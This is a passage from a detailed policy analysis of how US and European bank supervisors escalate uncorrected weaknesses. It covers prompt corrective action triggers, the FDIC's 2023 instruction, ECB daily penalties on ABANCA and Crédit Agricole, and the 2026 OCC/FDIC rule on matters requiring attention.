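GAO tried again in 2011, recommending that the agencies consider triggers tied to specific unsafe practices. It had surveyed 29 researchers, regulators and industry participants, and 18 of them thought an additional trigger would make the law more effective. The agencies agreed to consider the idea and formed a working group. In 2013 they raised the capital thresholds, but they never adopted other triggers. GAO still closed the recommendation as implemented, because it had asked the agencies only to consider the options. Federal Reserve officials later admitted that they had not carefully weighed the advantages and disadvantages of the options.

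Section 166 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that followed the financial crisis, requires the Federal Reserve to write rules for early intervention at large bank holding companies, based on forward-looking measures as well as capital. The deadline was January 2012. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule that year, with triggers based on liquidity, risk management and market prices, but never finished it. Officials told GAO that returning to it was not a priority, though they acknowledged that key parts of the proposal, including its market-based triggers and restrictions on dividends, were still missing from the Federal Reserve's other rules.

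The officials also objected that the design could discourage banks from using their cash in a crisis. Banks must hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a period of heavy withdrawals. A bank that faced penalties as soon as it fell below that minimum might cut lending or sell loans at a loss instead of spending the cash. A trigger based on whether the bank has a tested emergency funding plan would largely avoid this problem. Both Silicon Valley Bank and Signature had open findings on such plans.

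If a fall in a bank's share price automatically stopped its dividends, investors who expected the restriction would sell early and push the price down to the trigger. Traders who had bet against the bank would also gain from pushing the price that low. The 2012 proposal reduced this danger by using market prices only to start a closer supervisory review, which would not by itself have restricted the bank.

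### Fixed triggers against discretion

The main argument for a fixed trigger is that supervisors with a choice tend to forbear, meaning they hold off on enforcement in the hope that a bank will recover. Forbearance is tempting because closing a bank causes immediate, visible harm, while the harm from waiting is uncertain and may fall on someone else. Regulators told GAO that prompt corrective action helps state officials close failing banks despite strong pressure to forbear. Officials can tell the bank's owners and their political allies that the law requires them to act.

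A fixed rule also limits regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense. A supervisor who has grown too close to a bank's executives has less room to help them if the rule depends on a capital ratio. A large enough bank may still escape the rule. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks short of capital were more likely than small ones to receive help or extra time.

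An early trigger, however, will produce many false alarms, because few banks fail. In GAO's model, the average chance of failure within a year was about 2.8%, or 28 banks in 1,000. If a test caught 80% of the banks that would fail and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, it would flag about 22 failing banks and 97 others in every 1,000. About four in five alarms would be false, even during a banking crisis. Only two of more than 4,000 US banks failed in 2025, so in an ordinary year nearly every alarm would be false.

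This objection is decisive against closing or shrinking banks on an early signal. It is much weaker against a mild response, such as a pause in growth or an outside review, which does little harm to a healthy bank. Some flagged banks will also survive because the supervisor stepped in, so an alarm isn't necessarily a mistake when no failure follows.

Banks can also game a fixed measure. A bank just above a capital threshold has a reason to delay recording losses, and one that must hold more capital may buy riskier assets to keep up its returns. FDIC officials raised a related concern that the indicators relevant to the last crisis may be the wrong ones for the next. The usual answer is to use rules as a minimum and let supervisors act earlier on risks the rules miss. GAO takes this answer from a report by the Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks.

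Supervisors can game a trigger too, which is the harder problem. If a finding left open for three years required an order, examiners could close it and open a new one, much as they did with Wells Fargo's complaint system in 2013. If a rating of 3 required an order, supervisors who doubted their case could postpone the rating, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did in 2021 even without such a rule. Supervisors would still be using discretion, but at an earlier step, where outsiders are less likely to notice it. Capital triggers are harder to game because examiners don't set a bank's capital level, though they can influence it by making the bank recognize its losses. Any trigger based on findings or ratings needs some protection against such gaming, such as counting the time from when the weakness first appeared.

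### A deadline that examiners can waive in writing

After Signature failed, the FDIC tried a compromise. On August 29, 2023, it told examiners to consider escalating any finding that was repeated or still uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle, usually 12 to 18 months. A minor recommendation could become an MRBA, which was then the FDIC's most serious kind of finding, and an MRBA could become an enforcement action. An examiner who wanted to wait had to justify the delay in writing to the regional office, which made the final decision.

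The instruction kept the supervisor's discretion but changed the default from waiting to acting. Before it, an examiner had to build a case for acting but could wait without explaining why. Afterward, an examiner who chose to wait had to justify it in a memo with a name on it, which an inspector general might read after a failure. The memo also handles most false alarms with little work, since a good reason for waiting takes only a page or two to explain.

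According to GAO, the instruction would have required examiners to consider escalating Signature's liquidity findings as early as 2019, four years before the bank failed, though they might still have decided to wait. The FDIC set no time limit for the written justification, and an examiner who writes the same explanation every year will soon find it routine. FDIC officials told GAO in early 2024 that they planned to expect escalation in these cases, but in November 2024 GAO still described the policy as requiring examiners only to consider it.

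Examiners can't follow the instruction as written under the rule that took effect in November 2026. The FDIC no longer issues MRBAs, and examiners may not escalate the observations they now offer on lesser weaknesses. They could still apply the same deadline to an MRA, but it is unclear whether the FDIC requires them to.

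## The European Central Bank: deadlines backed by daily penalties

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises more than 100 of the largest banks in the euro area, can make a bank pay for a delay, whereas the FDIC's 2023 instruction made examiners explain one. It sets a deadline in a binding decision and warns that a penalty will build up for each day the bank is late. In November 2025 it charged the Spanish bank ABANCA €187,650 for finishing a climate-risk assessment 65 days late.

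### From expectation to penalty

The ECB calls a weakness a "finding" and the correction it asks for a "measure." If a bank doesn't carry out the measure properly and on time, supervisors may move to binding requirements or enforcement (Narring, Catarineu Rabell and colleagues, *Timely remediation for more resilient banks*, 2026). These powers come mainly from the SSM Regulation, the 2013 law that made the ECB a bank supervisor. A second law, Council Regulation 2532/98, limits the size of the penalties.

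| Step | Legal basis | What the bank faces |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation or recommendation | Published guides and letters to the bank | No legal duty, but a binding decision may follow |
| Binding decision with a deadline | Article 16 of the SSM Regulation | A legal duty to make the correction |
| Periodic penalty payment | Article 18(7) of the SSM Regulation; Article 4a of Regulation 2532/98 | Up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of breach |
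| Fine | Same articles | Up to 10% of annual turnover, or twice the profit gained or loss avoided |

Article 16 also allows the ECB to demand more capital, restrict a bank's business or dividends, and remove managers. The ECB could therefore limit a bank's growth, as the Federal Reserve did at Wells Fargo. In the worst cases, it can withdraw the bank's license.

A periodic penalty payment is meant to force a bank to comply, whereas a fine punishes a breach. The payments stop when the bank complies, or after six months at most, according to Mondaq's *ECB climate-related enforcement*. Fines follow a separate procedure. The ECB reports that it and national authorities conducted 370 sanctioning proceedings in 2025, a count that excludes periodic penalty payments.

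A bank with €10 billion in annual turnover takes in about €27.4 million a day, so the ECB could charge it up to 5% of that, or about €1.37 million, for each day of delay. Over six months, the penalties could reach about €250 million, or 2.5% of annual turnover.

The ECB has no fixed formula for setting penalties below the ceiling. When it penalized the French bank Crédit Agricole, it considered how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and the group's average daily turnover, according to the ECB's *Overall amount of periodic penalty payments to be paid by Crédit Agricole* (2026).

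### The climate-risk deadlines

In 2020 the ECB published a non-binding guide on how it expected banks to manage and disclose climate-related and environmental risks, such as those from lending heavily against houses that are likely to flood. In 2022 it ran a climate stress test, reviewed banks' practices and found shortcomings. It then sent each bank it directly supervised its own timetable for correcting them.

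The ECB's announcement of November 2, 2022 set three final dates for these timetables:

- by March 2023, banks were to classify their climate and environmental risks and assess the effect on their business;
- by the end of 2023, they were to include the risks in their governance, strategy and risk management;
- by the end of 2024, they were to meet all the remaining expectations, including those on capital planning and stress tests.

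When banks missed their dates, the ECB issued binding decisions. According to its annual report on supervision (ECB, 2026), it issued 37 on climate and environmental risk in 2023 and 2024, and 31 of them provided for daily penalties. In the vast majority of cases, the banks complied before the deadline. The ECB issued one more decision of this kind in 2025.

In December 2023, the ECB ordered ABANCA to carry out a materiality assessment, which means working out which climate and environmental risks could seriously affect the bank. ABANCA missed the deadline, and the ECB (2025) announced a penalty on November 10, 2025. It was the ECB's first financial penalty over climate and environmental requirements, according to Central Banking's *ECB fines Spanish bank for not complying with climate rules*. Three months later, the ECB (2026) announced a much larger penalty against Crédit Agricole for missing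 a deadline for the same kind of assessment.

| | ABANCA | Crédit Agricole |
|---|---|---|
| Binding decision | December 1, 2023 | February 8, 2024 |
| Deadline | March 31, 2024 | May 31, 2024 |
| Days of breach | 65 | 75 |
| Total penalty | €187,650 | €7,551,050 |
| Average per day | about €2,900 | about €100,700 |
| Announced | November 10, 2025 | February 13, 2026 |

ABANCA's deadline and number of days in breach come from ESG Post's *ECB fines ABANCA for failure to assess climate and environmental risks*. Each daily average is the total penalty divided by the number of days in breach.

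If the breaches were continuous from the deadlines, ABANCA complied in early June 2024 and Crédit Agricole in mid-August, both more than a year after March 2023, when the ECB first wanted these assessments. Most of the delay therefore came before any penalty could build up, while the ECB was still relying on letters and preparing its decisions. Each bank finished within about six months of the decision that set its binding deadline.

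### Whether the penalties made banks act

The high compliance rate is good evidence that binding deadlines work, but weaker evidence that the penalties attached to them do. The ECB does not report whether banks that received the six decisions without penalties were slower to comply. Banks had also known since 2020 what the ECB wanted, so many may have been close to complying when the decisions arrived.

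Banks appear to have done more than meet the deadlines. More than 90% of them now consider themselves materially exposed to climate and environmental risks, up from 50% in 2021, and all have some way of testing their finances against climate shocks. The ECB's pressure probably contributed, although the whole industry was under that pressure for several years and only some banks received a binding decision. The ECB still sees weaknesses in how individual banks measure these risks.

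With a warning in advance, each late day costs the bank money without a new order, but the ECB still needs a second proceeding to establish how long the breach lasted and set the total. It announced ABANCA's penalty about 17 months after the bank seems to have complied, and decided on Crédit Agricole's after nearly 18. A manager who missed the deadline could have changed jobs before the bank was penalized. Still, the bank knew during the breach that each extra day would add to the penalty, whereas Citigroup faced no daily charge fixed in advance when it missed its milestones.

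The penalties were far below the legal maximum. Crédit Agricole takes in more than €20 billion a year, so its maximum penalty would have been at least €2.7 million a day. The ECB charged it less than 4% of that.

Such a penalty is too small if the bank saves more than the penalty by delaying. Suppose a specialist costs a bank €150,000 a year. Crédit Agricole's daily penalty would cover the daily cost of about 245 specialists, probably more than it needed for a risk assessment, so delaying to save on staff would not have been worthwhile. ABANCA's would cover seven, so a bank that could postpone hiring a larger team might save more than it paid.

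The same charge gives a bank much less reason to hurry an expensive repair. If a bank must spend €500 million on new data systems and its cost of capital is 8% a year, each year of delay saves it €40 million, or about €110,000 a day, slightly more than Crédit Agricole paid per day. The charge would also stop after six months, even if the work took five years.

Crédit Agricole's penalty works out to about €37 million a year. That is close to Citigroup's 2024 fines divided by its years of delay, and far below the expected cost of Wells Fargo's asset cap. Public embarrassment may matter more to a very large bank than the money, though the ECB announces the penalty too late to speed up the overdue work.

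### Crédit Agricole's objection and the courts

Crédit Agricole responded to its penalty with "incomprehension," according to the law firm Peters & Peters. The bank said it had missed the deadline because answering the ECB in the required detail took extensive work.

The ECB had allowed less than four months between its decision and the deadline. That is short for a group with many businesses, though the bank had received its feedback letter in 2022 and most banks under similar decisions were on time. The objection is stronger when applied to how much detail the ECB requires. A bank can file an assessment on the due date and still be in breach if supervisors consider it insufficient. The ECB penalized both banks for not assessing their risks "sufficiently." Counting the days of breach is simple, but only once the ECB has judged when the work became good enough. A bank that cannot tell how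 much detail will satisfy the ECB may write far more than it needs to, or submit a thin assessment and hope it passes.

Crédit Agricole could challenge the penalty before the Court of Justice of the European Union. In July 2020 the EU's General Court annulled earlier fines that the ECB had imposed on the bank and two of its subsidiaries over their capital instruments, because the ECB had not adequately explained how it set the amounts. The court did not overturn the finding that they had broken the rules. The precedent gives the ECB a reason to calculate penalties carefully, which may partly explain why the totals take so long. In its public notice of the 2026 penalty, the ECB lists the factors it weighed but not how much each one counted.

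### A slower problem: risk data

The ECB has been trying to use the same escalation steps on a weakness that takes much longer to correct. Many banks cannot quickly add up their risks across the whole group because their data is unreliable or spread across separate systems. Citigroup's orders concerned a similar problem.

The ECB published a guide on risk data in May 2024. In 2025, after seeing too little progress, it began monitoring all the banks it directly supervises. Banks had to provide timelines and interim milestones for correcting their shortcomings and the root causes. Where the first measures did not bring timely results, supervisors moved to binding measures under Article 16, which they could follow with daily penalties. The ECB reports gradual progress. Senior managers have taken responsibility for risk data, but inspectors still find weaknesses in data governance and technology.

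Interim milestones are a sensible way to work within the six-month limit on penalties. A bank may need five years to replace its systems, but it can list every source of its credit data by June and move the first business to the new system by December. If the ECB put each milestone in a binding decision, it could impose penalties for delay at each stage. Choosing milestones that show real progress is difficult, because a bank can finish a plan or a list without making its data more accurate.

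In mid-2026, ECB supervisors had still not decided how far to escalate problems with risk data. In the ECB's *Interview with Central Banking* (2026), Sharon Donnery, a member of its Supervisory Board, called risk data a long-standing issue and said the ECB was "thinking about how to escalate that."

### Twelve thousand open measures

At the end of 2025, the banks that the ECB supervises directly had around 12,000 open measures, an average of about 100 each. This average is not comparable with the Federal Reserve's much lower ones, because the ECB counts every correction it has asked for, including those of very low severity.

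Narring and colleagues do not say how many of the 12,000 measures were overdue or how long measures usually take to close, so their figures cannot be used to calculate closure rates like those GAO calculated for US banks. The figures do show that the total fell. The ECB closed 1,200 more measures than it created in 2025, which implies a total of about 13,200 a year earlier, and by August 2026 the number had fallen by another 600.

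Some of that fall may have happened because measures became easier to close. Under a "tiered approach" that the ECB introduced in 2025, a bank can close a low-severity measure itself once it has acted, without sending documents or waiting for a supervisor to check. This spares banks the long waits for validation that US banks complain about. But closing a measure this way shows only that the bank believes it has fixed the problem.

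The change is part of a wider reform that began with a 2023 report to the ECB by a group of outside experts. According to Hedder's *ECB to Crack Down on Banks Ignoring Supervisory Demands*, a summary of a Bloomberg report, the experts found that late or inadequate correction "does not trigger any automatic escalation or reassessment." Bankers, meanwhile, told Bloomberg that they were struggling with the number of demands, and a senior manager at a major US bank said the ECB asked for more than all the bank's other regulators combined.

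The two criticisms are compatible. A supervisor who has to follow up a hundred measures at one bank has little time to build a case for escalating the five that matter most, and the bank's own staff face the same problem. The ECB has tried to deal with both by asking for less and acting sooner on what remains:

- In 2024 it began reforming its annual review of each bank, with more emphasis on prompt communication and escalation.
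- In 2025 it finished that review six weeks earlier than in previous years and concentrated the resulting decisions on the most serious weaknesses. Banks can now also follow the status of their measures and submit evidence online.
- For October 2026 it scheduled a one-off "refocusing exercise" to go through the accumulated measures and drop or simplify the follow-up of those that matter least.

Even after these changes, supervisors decide when to escalate. In the results of its 2025 review, the ECB said it had used binding measures against severe weaknesses and was ready to take enforcement action where banks had not adequately corrected long-standing ones.

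The refocusing exercise will show how supervisors use this discretion. They are to consider a measure's age along with its severity, its relevance and the bank's progress. An old measure may concern a product the bank no longer sells, so dropping it does no harm. But a measure may also be old because the bank has ignored it for years. If supervisors drop measures that banks have ignored, other banks will learn that they can get rid of a finding by waiting long enough.

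## The 2026 United States rule on when findings may be issued and escalated

On August 27, 2026, the OCC and the FDIC adopted a joint rule, effective November 2, that lets their examiners issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) only for a threat to a bank's finances or a violation of banking law. The rule also gives the first regulatory definition of an unsafe or unsound practice, the ground for many enforcement orders. The agencies received 36 comments on their October 2025 proposal, and the final rule (Federal Register, 2026) differs little from it. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has moved in the same direction through instructions to its staff.

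### The two tests

| | MRA | Unsafe or unsound practice |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation | Same |
| Harm to the bank | Has materially harmed its financial condition, or "could reasonably be expected to" if the conduct continues | Has materially harmed its financial condition, or is "likely" to if the conduct continues |
| Risk to the deposit insurance fund | Could reasonably be expected to present a material risk of loss | Likely to present a material risk of loss |
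| Violation of banking law | Enough by itself | Not part of the test, but a separate ground for an order |

The first row protects banks that take risks sensibly. A bank that loses money on farm loans in a drought has suffered harm, but it meets neither test if its lending was prudent. Prudence doesn't require best practice, so examiners cannot fault a bank merely because its peers do something better. The agencies declined to list prudent standards and reserved the right to call a widespread practice imprudent.

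The word "likely" in the new definition means that examiners have to show more than a possible loss to justify an order. Congress never defined an unsafe or unsound practice, and some courts have relied on a description that John Horne, then head of the savings and loan regulator, gave Congress in 1966. It covered imprudent conduct whose "possible consequences" include abnormal risk, loss or damage. Some commenters wanted the new definition to require a chance of at least 51%. The agencies refused to set any figure, because nobody can measure the chance of such events precisely. Examiners therefore don't have to show that harm is more likely than not.

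The MRA test is easier to meet. It covers harm under "current or reasonably foreseeable conditions," which can include several possible futures, not only the most probable one. For example, when interest rates might stay flat or rise sharply, examiners can issue an MRA based on the sharp rise if they have evidence that it is reasonably foreseeable. Under both tests, examiners must rely on "objective facts and sound reasoning" and explain their basis to the bank, which also gives the bank something specific to appeal.

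The agencies had planned to apply the definition to individuals too, but dropped this from the final rule. One employee can rarely do material harm to a very large bank, so under the definition a lender who made reckless loans there might have escaped any action, moved to a smaller bank and done the same again. Cases against individuals continue under the older standards.

### What counts as material financial harm

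Harm to financial condition means financial losses or other negative effects on a bank's capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. These are all the parts of the CAMELS rating except management, so a passive board or a weak internal audit department meets the test only if examiners can connect it to harm in one of the other five. Damage to a bank's reputation doesn't count unless it affects the bank's finances.

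The agencies left examiners to judge how large a loss has to be to count as material. Some commenters had proposed dollar amounts or a specific drop in the capital ratio instead.

The separate test for the insurance fund covers weaknesses that do no harm until a crisis. The agencies give the example of a bank without adequate arrangements for raising emergency cash. Its finances may be sound in normal times, but it is more likely to fail if depositors run, as they did at SVB and Signature. A small bank can also meet this test, because "material" refers to the risk of a loss, not its size.

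Examiners must also tailor both tests to the bank. As the risks from its size, complexity, activities and capital structure increase, three things change:

- a smaller harm is enough to count as material;
- examiners look for harm in more detail, for example in one business line instead of the whole bank;
- they expect more prudent conduct and more thorough corrections.

A rise in troubled loans in a single business line might justify an MRA at one of the largest banks, while examiners at a community bank may look only at the whole loan portfolio. The same percentage fall in capital could also be material at the large bank but not at the community bank.

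Several commenters found this tailoring confusing, and one objected that it lets small banks run larger risks for their size. The objection is correct, but without tailoring, almost no single weakness would be material at a bank with $2 trillion in assets, whose failure could do far more damage than a small bank's. The agencies rejected a proposal to publish a table of expectations by size because they thought it would restrict examiners' judgment too much. Examiners may therefore reach different conclusions about two banks of similar size, and neither bank can easily check why.

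### Which violations of law count

The text of the rule allows an MRA for any actual violation of a banking or banking-related law. As a matter of policy, the agencies intend to issue one only for a "substantive" violation, which means one of four kinds:

- a violation that is systemic or part of a pattern;
- one that has, or could be expected to have, more than a minimal effect on the bank's finances, the accuracy of its records or its customers;
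- one that requires, or could be expected to require, more than minimal repayment to the people affected;
- one that involves misconduct or self-dealing by insiders.

Because this limit is not in the regulation itself, the agencies could change it more easily than the financial tests.

Examiners can still tell a bank to correct a lesser violation, known as an "other violation." In its MRA manual, however, the OCC forbids examiners to prescribe how the bank should correct it, require a plan or track whether the bank has done so. The bank doesn't have to report back. The FDIC kept a stronger follow-up, under which examiners can issue an MRA if they return and find that the bank has not corrected the violation.

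The agencies will not issue MRAs for violations of federal consumer financial law at banks with more than $10 billion in assets, because they regard those violations as outside their authority. The responsible agency is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Fortune (2025) described in November 2025 as effectively not operating.

Under the new rule, examiners would have struggled to issue the OCC's 2010 MRA on complaints at Wells Fargo. They would have had to connect poor complaint handling to material financial harm or to a substantive violation that the OCC could cite, and they had not yet looked for the cause of the complaints. They could have offered an observation instead, which the bank could have ignored.

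### How the steps connect

The OCC revised two manuals to match the rule. It published the one on MRAs for the first time, according to its accompanying bulletin, *Bank Enforcement Actions, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). The table combines the two manuals.

| What examiners find | Usual response | Main limit on examiners |
|---|---|---|
| A weakness that does not meet the MRA test | Supervisory observation | They cannot require a plan or track the bank's response |
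| Imprudent conduct that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm | MRA | They generally give the bank a chance to correct it before any enforcement |
| An overdue MRA about financial harm | MOU | A missed deadline is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice |
| An unsafe or unsound practice, or a substantive violation | Cease-and-desist order if ordinary supervision does not resolve it | The order may contain only what is needed to correct the problem |
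| Serious control or security weaknesses that fall short of an MRA | Notice of deficiency | The OCC prefers to try ordinary supervision first |

OCC examiners send observations in writing, normally to executives rather than the board, and must state that the bank doesn't have to correct anything. They cannot turn an observation into an MRA merely because the bank ignored it, even over several examinations. The bank or its environment has to change enough for the weakness to meet the MRA test. But examiners can use the facts behind an observation to support a rating, so a bank that ignores many observations may still receive a lower rating.

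Once an MRA is overdue, the next step depends more on the type of problem than on the length of the delay. An MOU is the usual next step for a financial weakness, but the OCC generally considers it too weak for an unsafe or unsound practice or a substantive violation. Examiners can escalate an MRA to an order on financial grounds only if they show that material harm has become likely or has already happened. A bank can therefore be a year past its deadline and no closer to an order if the danger hasn't grown since examiners wrote the finding.

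The notice of deficiency fills part of the gap below the MRA. The OCC can use it at a large or complex bank for serious weaknesses in internal controls or risk management that meet neither test. But for such a weakness, examiners can only make a comment that the bank is free to ignore or recommend an enforcement action. They can no longer use an ordinary finding to tell the bank to fix the weakness and then check that it has.

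#### Time limits

The OCC aims to give a proposed MOU or order to the bank's board within 30 days of deciding to propose it. It aims to send a notice of deficiency within 30 days of the decision. The bank then normally has 30 days to submit a plan, and the OCC normally has another 30 to respond, so a bank could have an approved plan about three months after the decision. If the bank submits no acceptable plan, the OCC usually announces the order it intends to issue and gives the bank 14 days to object, though it can issue the order immediately if necessary. In an emergency that could cause the bank to fail, the target for a temporary cease-and-desist order is 21 days from the decision.

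These targets cover the paperwork after a decision. They don't force anyone to make the decision.

#### Follow-up, validation and de-escalation

If an order requires no plan, examiners must first check compliance within 120 days of signing, and then at least once in each supervisory cycle. As with an MRA, they must rely substantially on a satisfactory internal audit department, but they can ask for limited additional evidence if they have specific doubts about its work in one area.

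The OCC can end an order early if the order no longer serves a purpose, for example because the bank has sold the business it covered. It can also drop part of an order or replace it with a milder action once the bank's condition has improved. This helps a bank that has repaired nine of ten faulty systems but still faces restrictions designed for all ten.

The OCC has put more pressure on its staff to end some measures than to escalate others. Staff must justify and get approval for keeping a bank's special minimum capital ratio in place for more than 18 months, but they don't have to justify leaving an overdue MRA unescalated for any length of time. The FDIC's 2023 instruction, by contrast, required examiners to explain in writing why they were waiting to escalate.

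### One cybersecurity weakness under the tests

Suppose again that a bank with $40 billion in assets and $400 million in annual earnings runs its payment system on servers that no longer receive security updates. Examiners estimate that a ransomware attack would stop payments for several days and cost $120 million, or 30% of a year's earnings. They put the chance of such an attack at 15% a year.

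Running a payment system on unsupported software is imprudent, so whether an MRA is justified depends on how likely and how large the harm is. The agencies accept that technology weaknesses can meet the financial tests, but only "in limited circumstances." Their example is nearly the same as this one, and they note that other controls may not readily make up for unsupported systems and missing security updates. A 15% chance of losing nearly a third of a year's earnings is a real and foreseeable danger, so an MRA seems justified.

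Whether this is also an unsafe or unsound practice depends on how far ahead the examiners look. Over one year, a 15% chance is not "likely" in the ordinary sense. If the chance stays the same each year, the probability of at least one attack in five years is

1 − 0.85⁵ = 0.56, or 56%.

One commenter warned the agencies about this problem. The agencies answered that the right period depends on the facts, including how large and how certain the harm would be. Two careful examiners could therefore agree on every number and still disagree about whether the OCC has grounds for an order.

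Small changes in the facts also lead to different results.

| Change in the facts | Probable result |
|---|---|
| The servers handle only meeting-room bookings and connect to nothing important | Observation |
| A tested backup can restore payments within an hour, so an attack would cost about $2 million | Observation, or a notice of deficiency if security failings are serious or repeated |
| Criminals begin attacking the same software at other banks, and the yearly chance rises to 60% | Unsafe or unsound practice; a cease-and-desist order becomes possible |
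| The bank misses its deadline, but the danger is unchanged | MOU |
| The bank is a small community bank that would also lose 30% of a year's earnings | Uncertain, because the harm may not be material at a low-risk bank |

Examiners cannot avoid these judgments by citing the agencies' safety and soundness guidelines. Failing to meet a guideline is not a violation of law under the rule, although it can support a notice of deficiency.

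The new approach works best in the row about the tested backup. An examiner who followed a checklist might have issued the same finding with or without the backup, and the bank would have spent money replacing servers that posed little danger. Now the examiner has to ask what an attack would do. The risk is that the bank can dispute the estimates behind the answer, such as the 15% above, while it keeps running the old servers.

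### The Federal Reserve's separate course

The Federal Reserve changed its approach first. On November 18, 2025, it published operating principles that it had already given to its supervisory staff (Federal Reserve, 2025). The principles direct examiners toward material financial risks and away from "processes, procedures and documentation" that do not threaten a bank's soundness, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Fed releases new principles for bank supervision* (2025). Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, said the aim was to sharpen supervision, not narrow it.

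The Federal Reserve went further in a new version dated April 30, 2026, telling staff not to assume that current or past practices should continue. It also tightened the standards for MRAs, MRIAs and enforcement actions, according to Starling Insights' *US Fed Issues Updated Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) concluded that the changes on balance favor banks in both procedure and substance.

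The Federal Reserve's principles are instructions to staff, so it could adopt them without the public comment period that the OCC and the FDIC went through. A future vice chair could replace them just as quickly, while the other two agencies would normally need another rulemaking to change their tests.

The Federal Reserve may also have left its examiners a little more room on cybersecurity. Bowman said in a 2026 speech that banks should manage material non-financial risks, such as cybersecurity, as well as financial ones, according to *Vice Chair Bowman Elaborates on Supervisory Priorities and Examination Approach*, a summary by the consultancy Patomak. At the other two agencies, a security weakness that breaks no law must threaten material financial harm before examiners can issue an MRA.

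#### The manual for the largest banks

In January 2026 the Federal Reserve released a redacted version of its enforcement manual for the largest banks. The manual dates from October 2021, so it describes the system that the new principles are changing. It links enforcement mainly to ratings. A "deficient-1" rating like SVB's creates a presumption of informal action, and a "deficient-2" rating, the lowest grade, creates a strong presumption of formal action if it is for capital, liquidity or governance.

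After a downgrade, a proposed order goes through several reviews. The bank's supervisory team prepares a recommendation with a working group. The recommendation normally goes to a steering committee, whose heads can choose to wait and see whether the problem persists, and then to the chair of the operating committee that runs the program. The Board's lawyers review the recommendation and draft the order, the general counsel approves the draft, and the vice chair for supervision decides whether it should go ahead or go to a vote of the full Board. The bank sees the draft only after these steps. The Federal Reserve set no overall deadline for them.

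The Federal Reserve and the OCC also check corrections differently. Under the 2021 manual, Federal Reserve examiners usually had to test corrections themselves, even after a bank's internal auditors had approved them. For a complicated order, they could hold a final "capstone" examination and review old corrections again, particularly if more than three years had passed. The bank would not learn that it had complied with any one part of the order until the Federal Reserve ended the whole order. The OCC reports compliance with each article separately. The 2021 approach protects better against corrections that fail later, but the Federal Reserve has relaxed it under the 2025 principles.

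#### Reviews of old findings

The Federal Reserve and the OCC have also reviewed findings that their examiners issued under earlier standards. In early 2026, Federal Reserve examiners closed or downgraded findings that didn't meet the new standard. This can be sensible if a finding concerns missing paperwork. But if examiners downgrade a finding about a weakness that still exists, the bank is no longer required to correct it.

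The OCC's new manual is less clear about such cases. Examiners can close an MRA when the bank has corrected the problem or when the problem is no longer a concern because circumstances have changed. A change in the agency's standard fits neither condition. The rule's definition of an unsafe or unsound practice also applies only to future supervision and enforcement, so it doesn't automatically cancel old findings or orders.

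### The case for the rule

Supporters argue that examiners had been issuing too many findings about matters that would never hurt a bank. One commenter told the agencies that a high percentage of findings concerned non-financial risks and that bank employees were spending increasing time on examiners' demands. Another objected that examiners had been making policy privately, one bank at a time, when agencies should make it through public rules. A bank that knows the test can also hold examiners to it on appeal, which was hard when the standard was mostly a matter of custom.

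SVB's experience lends some support to the argument about focus, because only one of its 31 open findings concerned the interest-rate risk that ruined it. A board with that many findings may not know which one describes a problem that could close the bank.

The OCC expects the rule to save its banks more than $100 million a year combined, mainly because they will have fewer MRAs to address. It acknowledged that the saving is difficult to estimate precisely, and it based the figure on general evidence about costs, such as consultants' fees of $150 to $1,200 an hour. Divided evenly among the OCC's 986 institutions, $100 million is about $101,000 each, or roughly 85 hours of consulting at the highest rate. The largest banks would probably save far more than the average. The FDIC said it lacked the information to estimate a saving.

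This saving is small compared with the cost of a large failure. The FDIC's first estimate of the loss from SVB and Signature was $22.5 billion. If weaker supervision caused one extra loss of that size every 225 years, it would cancel the minimum saving of $100 million a year. The comparison is rough because the saving could be much larger and covers only OCC banks, and the OCC supervised neither SVB nor Signature. Still, the financial case depends much more on whether the rule makes failures more or less likely than on what banks save on consultants. The OCC concedes that a narrower MRA standard could delay the discovery of risks, but it considers this unlikely because examiners will concentrate on the most dangerous ones.

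### The case against it

Opponents argue that controls usually fail before finances do. A bank that doesn't check borrowers' incomes can report good profits for years, until the economy weakens and the loans go bad. If examiners have to wait for a clear connection to financial harm, the problem may be expensive or impossible to correct by the time they act. Some commenters added that banks will neglect controls if they know examiners can insist only on financial results.

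The agencies replied that these commenters had not shown that poor policies and procedures predict financial trouble, and that the claim did not match their own supervisory experience. They offered no figures of their own. The cases so far support both sides. Poor handling of complaints hid a serious problem at Wells Fargo, while SVB's supervisors focused on procedures and missed the bond losses.

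Rare disasters are a harder problem for the rule. If a weakness has a 2% chance each year of destroying a bank, harm is not likely, so examiners could not call the weakness unsafe or unsound on that ground. They could perhaps issue an MRA, since the test for one covers a range of foreseeable outcomes. But if the bank failed to correct the weakness, they would have no financial basis for an order until the chance rose. A test that multiplied the probability of harm by its size would handle such cases better. The agencies do let examiners consider the size of the harm when choosing how far ahead to look, which helps somewhat.

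Other commenters pointed out that a bank can damage the financial system without suffering much itself. The agencies answered that risk to the financial system is separate from the soundness of an individual bank.

#### Whether the test could have caught Silicon Valley Bank

The agencies claim that the MRA test "would have been capable of proactively addressing" the risks behind SVB's failure. They argue that, throughout 2022, examiners could have considered a large rise in interest rates reasonably foreseeable and issued an MRA about the bank's exposure to it.

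This is probably true, and it counters the criticism that the test always requires losses to appear first. But examiners could have issued the same finding under the old standards, and they waited until November 2022. The new test would have helped only if it had led them to look at the bonds sooner, which it might have done by drawing their attention away from technology and vendors. But the bank's unrealized losses already exceeded its capital by the end of September 2022, so an MRA issued partway through that year would have left the bank little time to correct the problem.

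The rule could also have made other parts of SVB's supervision harder. Supervisors downgraded the bank largely because of weak governance, and the rule would have required them to tie each governance finding to expected financial harm or a violation of law. They already felt they needed a very strong case before acting. A requirement to show objective facts and sound reasoning is fair to banks, but cautious supervisors may treat it as another reason to gather more evidence.

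#### AI-enabled attacks

In October 2026 the agencies faced a call in the Senate to drop the limits because AI had increased the risk of cyberattacks. The rule already accounts for some of that risk, since a weakness comes closer to meeting both tests if AI makes an attack on it more likely. A change in a bank's operating environment can also justify turning an old observation into an MRA.

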